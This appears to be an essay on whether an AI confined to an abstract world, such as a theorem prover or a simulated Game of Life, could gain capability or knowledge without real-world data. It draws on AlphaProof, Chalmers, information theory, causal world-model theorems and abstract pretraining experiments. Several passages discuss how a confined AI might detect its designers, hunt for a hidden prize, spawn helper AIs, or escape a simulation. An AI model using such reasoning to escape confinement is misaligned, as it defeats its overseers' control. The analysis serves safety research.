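Practising on these exercises also helped with mathematics. For one model with 7 billion parameters, previously trained mainly for programming, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and the average on programming tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6.

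The "zero" applies only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from huge amounts of text and code, most of it written by people. A model with random settings would almost never write a working program, so the process would have had very little to build on. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1, a general model of similar size, gained 3.2 points overall from the same method, while the programming model gained 10.2. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model trained on human text and code can go on to teach itself, but we can't tell from their experiment how far a model without that training would get.

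AlphaProof raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind combined AlphaZero's method with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Before the main stage of learning by trial and error, AlphaProof received:

- about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematical writing
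- about 300,000 examples of single steps from proofs that people had written in Lean
- about 80 million formal problems, which another language model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language.

AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the formal problems and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Some of the translations were inaccurate, but that did no harm, since AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem. This stage took the equivalent of 4,000 specialised chips running for 20 days.

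The gain came largely from better guesses about what to try. After training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, with 300 simulated lines of search per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before trying again. This raised its success rate on the olympiad set by another 15 percentage points.

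At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of all. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems and matched a silver medallist's score, but it needed days of computing. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers reported limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. The field moves fast, and by late 2026 these results were too old to show the limit of what AI can prove.

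Stronger results wouldn't settle the dispute about sealed AIs either, if the systems behind them had also learned from human writing. Besides solved problems, that writing contains the definitions that turned out to be fruitful, the lemmas worth remembering and many generations of judgement about which questions are interesting. Some of the mathematics in it came from contact with the world, since people developed geometry partly by measuring land and calculus partly by studying motion. When a system trained on such writing proves something new, nobody can tell how much of the proof it could have found without that training.

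A better test would start from bare axioms, as Minimo did, let the system build its own lemmas, and use about as much computing power as AlphaProof. None of these experiments combined all three. Given AlphaZero's success, a sealed AI could very likely become an excellent prover in an area where people had already chosen the axioms and the kinds of problem. We don't yet know whether it could build up a deep body of mathematics on its own. I expect it would have more trouble choosing what to prove than proving it.

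### Self-improvement without a universe

The experiments support Wei Dai's view that a theorem prover can improve itself without a simulated universe. Minimo and AlphaZero both improved, though Minimo's only environment was a proof checker and AlphaZero's was a game.

These systems generally improve with practice, but none writes a provably better successor, as Wei Dai's imagined prover would. Improvement without a guarantee is good enough for theorem proving because the program that checks the proofs stays the same. If a round of training makes the prover worse, the prover will waste time on bad ideas, but it still can't get a false proof past a sound checker.

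A prover also doesn't need a simulated universe to make "action" and "utility function" precise, contrary to cousin_it's fallback argument. In AlphaProof, the situation at any moment is a list of assumptions and goals, the actions are proof steps, and the system loses one point for every step, which encourages short proofs. Hubert and colleagues call this setup an environment, but it contains no physical space and no body.

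In *The Friendly AI Game*, cousin_it was right to doubt that self-improvement requires uncertainty about the facts of the universe, since AlphaZero improved while knowing the rules of its game completely. Practice with uncertain facts may still help, as Wei Dai suggested, but an AI can also practise on the mathematics directly. The rules of chess already determine the result of perfect play from every position. AlphaZero can't calculate that result, so it learns to estimate it well, and AlphaProof learns in the same way to estimate how much of a proof remains.

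Running inside a simulated universe also slows the AI down. To run a computer made of Game of Life cells, the real machine has to update many cells for each operation the simulated computer performs, so the same AI would run much faster directly on the real machine. The AI could build itself a bigger computer out of cells, but the real machine would have to simulate that as well, and each tick would take longer. Wei Dai similarly remarked that an AI inside a simulation can't improve itself by acquiring more computing resources.

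A simulated universe might still be a good place to practise, since simple rules can produce a lot of structure to learn. But a theorem prover could run the Game of Life as an ordinary program when useful, without being confined to it. Wei Dai's plain theorem prover looks like the better design for the questions cousin_it wanted to ask.

### Minds without senses

A more basic objection is that an AI with no body or senses couldn't think at all, and so couldn't really do mathematics. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers examines the thesis that "thinking requires having had the capacity to sense". He defines sensing broadly, to include input from the outside world, sensory experience and picture-like mental images, and asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any of these.

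The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they can't feel each other. Avicenna held that the man would still be sure of his own existence. The man does have senses, even if he isn't using them, so Chalmers turns to an AI that has none. It begins with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers finds this conceivable, and he argues that what is conceivable is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several candidates for such a reason:

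- **Concepts might consist partly of sensory experience.** This is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist who argues that human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that an AI might have concepts of another kind.
- **Thoughts might depend on connections with the environment.** This is plausible for thoughts about water, but it gives little reason to doubt that a being without senses could think that two plus two is four.
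- **Thinking might depend on tools outside the head, such as notebooks.** Chalmers himself helped to develop the view that some thinking does, but his argument for it assumed that other thinking doesn't.
- **Science might discover that all human thinking involves some hidden process that requires senses.** The AI would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would be in many ways as good as thinking.

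Philosophers disagree about whether conceivability is a good guide to possibility, so the argument isn't conclusive. But theorem proving doesn't depend on it. The theorem prover Minimo found valid proofs without any sensory input, and those proofs are valid whether or not Minimo was thinking.

Chalmers thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. Chollet's remarks about brains and bodies may therefore be right about humans, but they don't show that every possible mind needs a body. Wei Dai's theorem prover is closer to a pure thinker than cousin_it's AI, which can observe the cells around it.

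Chalmers accepts that some concepts require a connection with the things they are about, so a pure thinker might be able to prove that there are infinitely many primes but be unable to think about water. He is cautious even about geometry, which may involve spatial thinking.

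## Facts about the outside world: why reasoning cannot supply them

Even if a pure thinker could think about water, it couldn't work out whether Finland has any. Arithmetic is the same in a world with Finnish lakes and a world without them, so no proof can show which one is real. Sotala's objection to cousin_it rests on facts of this kind, and information theory makes the objection precise.

### The limit in bits

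A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of possibilities. If there are 1,024 equally likely worlds, ten answers are enough to identify the real one, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a world W and a message M, it is

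I(W; M) = H(W) − H(W | M).

H(W) is the uncertainty about the world before anyone reads the message, which is 10 bits in this example. H(W | M) is the average uncertainty remaining afterwards. A message that answers five of the ten questions leaves 32 possible worlds, or 5 bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with the world is 5 bits. A proof that 2,147,483,647 is prime rules out none of the 1,024 possible worlds, so its mutual information with the world is zero.

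Now suppose an AI has a design D, receives inputs X and produces an output A, and has no other contact with the world. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; X, D).

An AI's output can't contain more information about the world than its inputs and design together contain. If people in two different worlds would build the same AI and give it the same inputs, the AI will behave the same way in both, so nobody can tell from its output which world it is in. A more intelligent AI makes better use of its inputs and design, but it has nothing else to work from.

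Suppose a fully sealed AI has to name the real world out of the 1,024, and its design holds no clue either. Whatever it answers, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so a program that always names world number 1 does as well as one that thinks for a million years before answering.

If someone first sends the AI a 5-bit message, it could receive any of 32 messages. It can settle on one answer for each, so it can be right in at most 32 of the 1,024 worlds, and its chance of success is at most 32/1,024, or 1 in 32. Choosing answers at random doesn't raise this limit. The limit holds however well the AI reasons, though a poor reasoner might misread the message and do worse.

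The same arithmetic applies in computer security. In one example from *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013), a program publishes the last 9 bits of a 64-bit secret. A spy then has a 1 in 2^55 chance, or about one in 36 quadrillion, of guessing the whole secret on the first try. Another program reveals the entire secret in about one case in eight and almost nothing otherwise. It reveals fewer bits on average, but the spy's first guess is right more than one time in eight. So the average number of bits doesn't determine the chance of a right answer. The limit of 32 in 1,024 holds because a 5-bit message can take only 32 forms.

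Ordinary facts work the same way as the toy worlds. Suppose someone asks a sealed AI for the Finnish word for "dog" and tells it only that the word has five letters from a 29-letter alphabet. There are 20,511,149 such strings, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer *koira* to the others.

Despite this limit, a sealed AI can draw new conclusions from what it has been given, as AlphaZero did from the rules of chess. It could also write down descriptions of all 1,024 worlds and be certain that one of them was true of ours, but someone else would have to pick it out.

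A sealed AI can also do better than 1 in 1,024 if some worlds are more likely than others and its prior reflects this. If one world's true probability were one half, the AI could guess that world and be right half the time. This success would come from its prior, which is part of its design.

### What gets into a sealed universe by accident

The people who design a simulated universe can't avoid leaving traces of themselves in it. Conway's rules, for example, belong to a family in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. There are 2^18 such sets of rules, so the choice of one carries at most 18 bits of information about the designers. On a real computer, the grid would probably also need an edge, and a width of exactly 65,536 (2^16) cells would suggest that the designers count in binary. The AI's own program could hold much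 more information about the people who wrote it, up to 8 million bits if it is a megabyte long, although most of the program may concern only how to search for proofs.

An AI could use such traces. In *The Friendly AI Game*, jimrandomh proposed hiding something in a simulated universe that would give the AI its maximum score and then stop the run. Another commenter, Giles, replied that if escape was too hard, the AI might find it plausible that jimrandomh had designed its world, and start looking for the hidden prize.

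The question in the utility function is another trace, and the AI in Johnicholas's story used it as a clue. A 1,000-character question, at 8 bits a character, can carry up to 8,000 bits, but it will carry far fewer about our world unless people deliberately put data into it.

People also send information into the simulation when they restart a program after reading its output. If they try eight versions and keep the one whose answers they like best, their choice can contribute at most three bits of information to the design of the next version.

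cousin_it's AI couldn't use any of these clues itself, because its prior rules out an outside world. But a commenter called wasistdas pointed out that it might build other AIs to help it, that those AIs needn't share its prior, and that they could discover that their maker was wrong about the universe.

Clues like these could lead an AI to suspect that there is an outside world without revealing much about it. Suppose AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment, is placed inside the arcade game Pac-Man, where it sees only a maze, some dots and four ghosts. One hypothesis is that the maze and its rules are all there is. Another is that the laws of string theory produced a universe in which apes evolved into people, who invented computers, then Pac-Man, then AIXI, and locked AIXI in the game. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same screen, so playing can't change their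 relative probability, which depends only on AIXI's prior. The prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit it takes to describe. If the second hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits, AIXI will always consider it 2^1,000 times less likely.

This is a strong argument that AIXI could never learn about us in particular, but a weaker one that it would never suspect an outside world. It takes bits to describe the maze's shape and the ghosts' behavior. A hypothesis about a designer might account for some of that detail, and it isn't obvious whether the complete description would be shorter with a designer or without one. But even if AIXI were sure that the game had makers, it would face a vast range of possible makers, and it couldn't tell from the maze what language they speak.

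### How far a little data goes

Once an AI has some data, its intelligence matters a great deal, and Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ on Earth is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star per second, and each change gives one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell.

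After years of work, humans have two main theories. The grid may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may show the state of a cellular automaton, a universe of cells like the Game of Life. Ten years later another grid begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. Over the following ages, humans work out much of the aliens' physics and psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and escape the simulation they have been living in.

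Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein did not come close to using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted that there is a limit to what can be learned from data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. But he thought the limit was far above anything that people achieve. Four million bits are enough, in principle, to pick out one of 2^4,000,000 equally likely worlds.

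titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, disputed the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal agreed that the first few frames would tell an AI a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, some marks disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. After this, the returns diminish quickly. Once the AI has worked out that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on takes very large pictures that contain hardly any information.

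More seriously, the video doesn't contain the relevant evidence. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, so two falling apples should drift together. But the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only a few trillionths of a newton. titotal estimated that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. The webcam would show two apples falling side by side at the same rate, which would look like evidence against Newton to anyone who had never heard of the Earth.

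To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume an object out of view that was some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It could more simply suppose that the ground exerts a constant pull on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. (Einstein built general relativity on the idea that gravity and steady acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough room, so a video from such a room couldn't separate them.)

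Physicists got their evidence with special equipment. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 1790s, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence favouring general relativity over Newton's theory came from a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun.

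titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The pictures of an apple and some grass near the start of the post were computer graphics, and the programs that made them contained neither theory of gravity. An AI that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about how the pictured apple falls. Programmers can make an apple on a screen follow any rules they like, so even a perfect view of a simulated apple needn't tell a confined AI anything about real ones.

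Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it might seem. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would be considering general relativity, possibly while favoring Newton's theory. titotal took him to mean that the AI would give Newton's theory a high probability and Einstein's a fairly high one, and argued against that. An AI could write down Einstein's equations while exploring geometry, without a webcam, but to rely on those equations it would need evidence against the rival theories. In Yudkowsky's own story, a planet full of geniuses still had two theories left after years of work, and used 128 new bits to decide between them.

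A fully sealed AI receives no data from the outside world, not even one frame of video. If an AI is given outside data, the amount matters less than whether any of it depends on the fact in question.

### When records can't replace an experiment

An AI can have endless records on exactly the right subject and still be unable to answer a question. Suppose it has data on a huge number of bookshops, showing whether each one advertises and whether it is busy:

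| | Busy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises | 40% | 10% |
| Doesn't advertise | 10% | 40% |

The owner of a quiet shop asks whether advertising would help. At least two explanations fit the table:

- **Advertising brings in customers.** Half of all shops choose to advertise. Of those, 80% become busy, compared with 20% of the rest.
- **Customers pay for advertising.** Half of all shops are busy for some other reason, such as a good location. Of those, 80% spend money on advertising, compared with 20% of the quiet ones.

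Both explanations produce the same percentages, so data on a million more shops wouldn't help to choose between them. But what would happen if every shop began to advertise depends on which one is true. If advertising brings in customers, 80% of shops would be busy, but if customers pay for advertising, the figure would stay at 50% and the owner would have wasted the money. The records have zero mutual information with the answer to the owner's question, so an AI that starts out considering the two explanations equally likely will still consider them equally likely after reading every record.

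*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a similar two-variable case. A program can learn perfectly how often each combination of X and Y occurs and still be unable to tell which causes the other, unless it can make further assumptions about how the data arose. Additional data from a setting where something has changed may allow it to tell. In the bookshop example, a town whose council suddenly paid for every shop to advertise would provide such data.

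Records can therefore take the place of an experiment if it has already happened, deliberately or by accident, and somebody wrote down the result. An AI supplied with medical journals can read about thousands of drug trials, but if the trial it needs never took place, it can't ask for one. An AI connected to the outside world could run a new experiment, for example by buying advertisements for some randomly chosen shops and counting the customers.

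### What a capable agent must have learned

Two papers from Google DeepMind suggest that an AI could not use some all-purpose trick to do well in our world without learning how that world works, at least if the AI can handle a wide range of situations.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and gets a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody then changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent what has changed. They proved that if the agent always makes the best decision after such changes, an outsider could use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causes and probabilities behind its score. If the agent's decisions are only close to the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

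A simple case shows how such a reconstruction can work. An agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. It scores 1 if it has the umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half. The agent is then told that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. An agent that starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 3/8 is behaving as if p were 0.2, because 3/8 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 1/2.

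An outsider can test an agent's knowledge of causes in a similar way. Suppose somebody tampers with a barometer so that it shows low pressure, and tells the agent about the tampering. If the agent still takes its umbrella because of the reading, it has learned that low readings go with rain, but not that changing the reading doesn't affect the weather.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.
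- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent copes with every change that acts on a variable without depending on the others, and with every random mixture of such changes.
- The environment isn't one of a vanishingly rare set of finely balanced exceptions.

Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold for decisions that do affect the environment. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), claims a version of it "even under mediation", meaning for such decisions.

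*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

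The agent needn't be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must contain a more accurate model.

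To extract the model, the outsider gives the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together and sees which it pursues. One goal might be to get a certain result at most r times in n attempts, and the other to get it more than r times. A capable agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the outsider can roughly estimate the result's probability from the value of r at which the agent switches.

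Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where it recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. The proof assumes the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of it.

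An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals in a familiar environment than to cope with a changed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that when two things vary together, the probabilities of moving between states are usually consistent with either one causing the other. An agent can plan well with those probabilities without knowing which is the cause, but if somebody changes how the environment works, it may need to know.

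Together with the information limit, these theorems support Sotala's argument. An AI that could achieve a wide range of long-term goals in our world would have to contain an accurate model of much of it, and a fully sealed AI has no way to get one. A perfect model of the Game of Life would meet this requirement only for goals inside the Game of Life. Rewarding the AI for success wouldn't solve the problem because, as Richens and Everitt note, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

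AIs connected to the real world face limits too. Richens and colleagues expect that where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, an agent will have to learn as it goes, no faster than the world responds. For example, an AI can't shorten a five-year drug trial by thinking faster.

But the theorems concern agents that already perform well without practice. They don't show that a sealed AI would be slow to model our world once it had data, so cousin_it could still be right about its ability to learn.

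## Whether ability learned in abstract worlds carries over to real tasks

To test directly whether ability learned in abstract worlds carries over, researchers would train one copy of a learning program on data unrelated to our world, then on real data, and compare it with a copy trained only on the real data. They have run small versions of this test, mostly with language models, because these can learn to predict the next item in any sequence of symbols. If the abstract training helps, the ability has transferred, meaning the model can use in one setting what it learned in another.

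### Learning from random programs

The most abstract training data come from random programs. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) compares two monkeys to explain the value of such data. One types at random on a typewriter and will take an absurdly long time to produce the works of Shakespeare. The other types at random on a computer and will produce them sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them, and the regularities in language mean that program can be shorter than the works themselves. In general, the output of random programs contains much more pattern than random typing, and a model might learn to recognise patterns from it.

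In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on such data to approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that considers every computable pattern. Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N mistakes in total when predicting a sequence generated by an N-bit program. The researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. They then tested the networks on 15 kinds of exercise, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, showed a "small increase in accuracy" over random guessing. This is weak evidence for cousin_it's view, since random guessing is easy to beat and the exercises were also abstract.

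Bloem trained a model on artificial data and tested it on real data. The training data came from small neural networks with random settings, which turned strings of random or repeated characters into new strings. Many of the results went through further random networks. After training on about 20 million of these strings, and no human writing, the model had to predict characters in Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code. With 256 possible characters, blind guessing takes 8 bits per character, and the model needed fewer on all the test data. On the real data it also beat a Markov model, a simple program that counts which characters have followed the last few in the same passage. Larger models did better still. On most of the artificial test data, though, the Markov model predicted better.

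A model can predict German without having seen any before because the passage itself supplies the information. If *koira* ("dog") has already appeared three times in a Finnish text, a model can predict an *a* after the next *koir* without any information about what the word means. Bloem's model had learned to find regularities in whatever text it received. It contained no facts about Germany or Finland, so the limit in bits still holds.

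Bloem also trained the model further on Wikipedia or the source code of Linux, and compared it with a copy that started from random settings. The model with abstract training reached a similar final level about a million strings sooner, and Bloem suspects that more careful tuning would remove the small remaining gap. The abstract training therefore sped up later learning but probably didn't raise the level the model could finally reach. It also took 20 million strings to save one million, which is worthwhile only if the same model is then used for many tasks.

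Most random programs have little to teach. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, added a second model, the generator, to look for useful ones. Both models start with random settings:

1. The generator writes programs, and a computer runs them.
2. The learner trains to predict their output.
3. The generator receives a reward for each program and adjusts itself to write more programs like the best ones.

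The generator gets the most reward for programs whose output would move the learner's settings in the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. Output that the learner already predicts well hardly moves the settings, and noise moves them in unrelated directions. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because random bytes make any output harder to predict without adding anything to learn.

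Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences, without training it on any of them. They measured its loss, the average number of bits it still needed to specify each byte of real data. As they spent more computing power C on self-play, the loss fell along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

E is the level the curve approaches, and α determines how fast it gets there. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computing power would remove about a fifth of the gap between L and E. The actual values of α were comparable to those for models trained directly on natural data, so the gap closes at a similar rate, but E can still be much higher for a model that has no facts. Progress was much slower when the programs were random and no generator chose among them.

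### How complex an abstract world should be

A confined AI would live in a world with one set of rules, so the choice of rules matters. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, studied this with the one-row worlds of cells that Finzi and colleagues later used. They selected a set of rules and trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on each. Then they froze the inside of each model and trained only new input and output layers for four tasks: easy and hard puzzles about coloured shapes on a grid, predicting the moves of strong human chess players, and finding the best moves in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps. They compared the results with those of a model whose inside was still random.

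Models from complex worlds generally did better. Zhang and colleagues measured complexity by how hard it was to compress a world's history, and correlated it with performance:

| Task | Measure of performance | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy grid puzzles | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard grid puzzles | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
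| Nim | Speed in reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. That share is about 54% for the easy puzzles but only 15% for the hard ones and 19% for chess, so complexity does not explain most of the differences on the hard puzzles or in chess.

More complexity doesn't always help. Worlds that soon become uniform or repetitive gave poor results, and so did some chaotic ones, such as rules 105, 146 and 150, on the hard puzzles and chess. The best worlds for chess had lasting structures that interacted in complicated ways. Finzi and colleagues' results with rules 30 and 54 fit this pattern.

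A model needs only the current row to predict the next one, yet models trained on complex worlds also used earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues think this use of history helped with the later tasks. When they shuffled the rows, the models took much longer to learn the easy puzzles.

They conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". The evidence is too weak to support such a broad claim. Most of the models never got above 20% accuracy at Nim, and every model needed further training on the task itself. But the results favour cousin_it's choice of world, because the Game of Life can give a model plenty to predict. The nearly empty version cousin_it wanted might offer much less to learn from.

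In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of the simulated world for every sequence. Each world is a grid of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random settings determines how the grid changes. To predict the next grid, the model has to work out the current rules from the earlier grids. This is much closer to practice at learning than applying one fixed rule would be. An AI that already knows the rules of its only universe would get none of this practice unless it ran other universes as programs inside its own.

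Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on web text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. For a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), training on the grids first lowered perplexity on web text by about 6%, for example from 20 to 18.8. The model also needed only about 63% as many tokens to match the final perplexity of a model trained without the grids.

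The grids also prepared a model better than human writing did. A model trained first on grids reached 5% better perplexity than one trained first on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, about ten times as much data. On reasoning tests, the success rate on school mathematics rose only from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts at each problem, while the score on a mixed set of tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts. Simpler grids helped most when the model went on to train on code, and more complex grids helped most when it went on to mathematics or web text.

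### A short abstract course before human text

Simple exercises can have a similar effect. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or matching brackets, and then taught them other skills. Practice at matching brackets raised a model's accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. The effect depended on both the exercise and the skill. Practice at removing duplicates raised accuracy at sorting from about 83% to 94%, but lowered accuracy at a form of addition from 76% to 45%. Practice with a cellular automaton raised accuracy at the same addition task to 91%.

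Jiang and colleagues then used the exercises as a short course before ordinary training. After about 2 million tokens of exercises, a model reached the usual loss on web text with 55% as much text, or nearly 300 million fewer tokens. With a similar course, models needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for mathematics. The benefit continued in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and also appeared in later tests of language, programming and common sense.

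These savings come from the exercises making the model better at learning. The exercises can't have taught it facts that appeared only in the text it skipped, so it reached the same average loss by predicting other things better. This is the kind of advantage cousin_it's claim needs, because it comes from data without facts and helps the model learn from data that contain them.

In larger experiments, of up to 100 billion tokens, *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models first on formal derivations (step-by-step proofs in symbolic logic) and then on language. These models reached 80% accuracy on linguistic tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than models trained without the logic. A sealed theorem prover would produce many such derivations, so its ordinary work might also prepare it for language.

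In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to keep track of a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. If someone adds A and B, removes an item and then adds C, the stack contains A and C. After this practice and ordinary training on text, the models answered questions that require several steps of reading. Their average score on the hardest set rose by up to 3.9 points out of 100, although they were no better at predicting text.

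The gains came on questions where each step depends on the one before, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Questions that compare separate facts, such as which of two directors was born first, showed no consistent gain. When the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first to come out, the models did worse on the reading questions than models with no abstract training.

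Stack practice helped when it came before the text, helped far less when the researchers mixed the two, and didn't help when it came after. This is encouraging for a sealed AI, which would have to do its abstract training before it learned any facts.

But somebody has to choose the abstract world, and that choice can bring in information about the real one. Jiang and colleagues chose the exercises for their larger tests based on how well they had worked on Wikipedia text and Java code. Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though not to train the learner. Such choices bring in only a few bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model Finnish but can still affect the result. Choosing between a stack and a queue takes one bit, and that choice decided whether the training helped. The makers of a sealed AI could get this information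 by first testing other copies on real tasks.

Games can also give a model practice without teaching it facts about the real world. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to improve language models' reasoning, including in mathematics. The models learn through self-play but, like Absolute Zero's, have already trained on human text, so any gain in mathematics may come from better use of what they had read. AlphaZero learned without human text, but it used a separately trained copy for each game, so its results aren't evidence of transfer, even from chess to shogi.

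### Models with part of the world left out

Researchers can also test this by training a model on human writing with some of the facts removed. If the model reasons and learns as well as one trained on the full text, the missing facts affected only its knowledge. If it does worse at tasks that don't require those facts, knowledge of the world contributes to general ability.

One way to keep facts from a model is to filter its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a safety measure for models that anyone can download, since a user can't easily bring out knowledge that the training text never contained. This kind of filter removes selected material but leaves most human writing, which is full of people, objects, causes and arguments. Even if the filtered model lost no general ability, we would therefore learn little about an AI without any facts.

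Excluding all text published after a cutoff year removes much more. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its makers had to train it from scratch because telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events. They also avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, since these can insert present-day facts into old text.

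*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models of this kind by the number of bits they need per byte of text from before and after their cutoffs:

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |
| Talkie, before conversational training | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
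| TypewriterLM, before conversational training | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

All the models predict later text less well, as expected. TypewriterLM's training text stops four years before Finland became independent, for example, and the model couldn't have worked out by reasoning that this would happen. But the drop is no steeper for the historical models than for Llama, so it gives no sign that they cope unusually badly with new material. The ratios are only a rough guide, because each model has a different cutoff and is therefore tested on different text. They also reflect changes in vocabulary and style as well as new facts, and they don't measure how fast a model would learn if trained on the later text.

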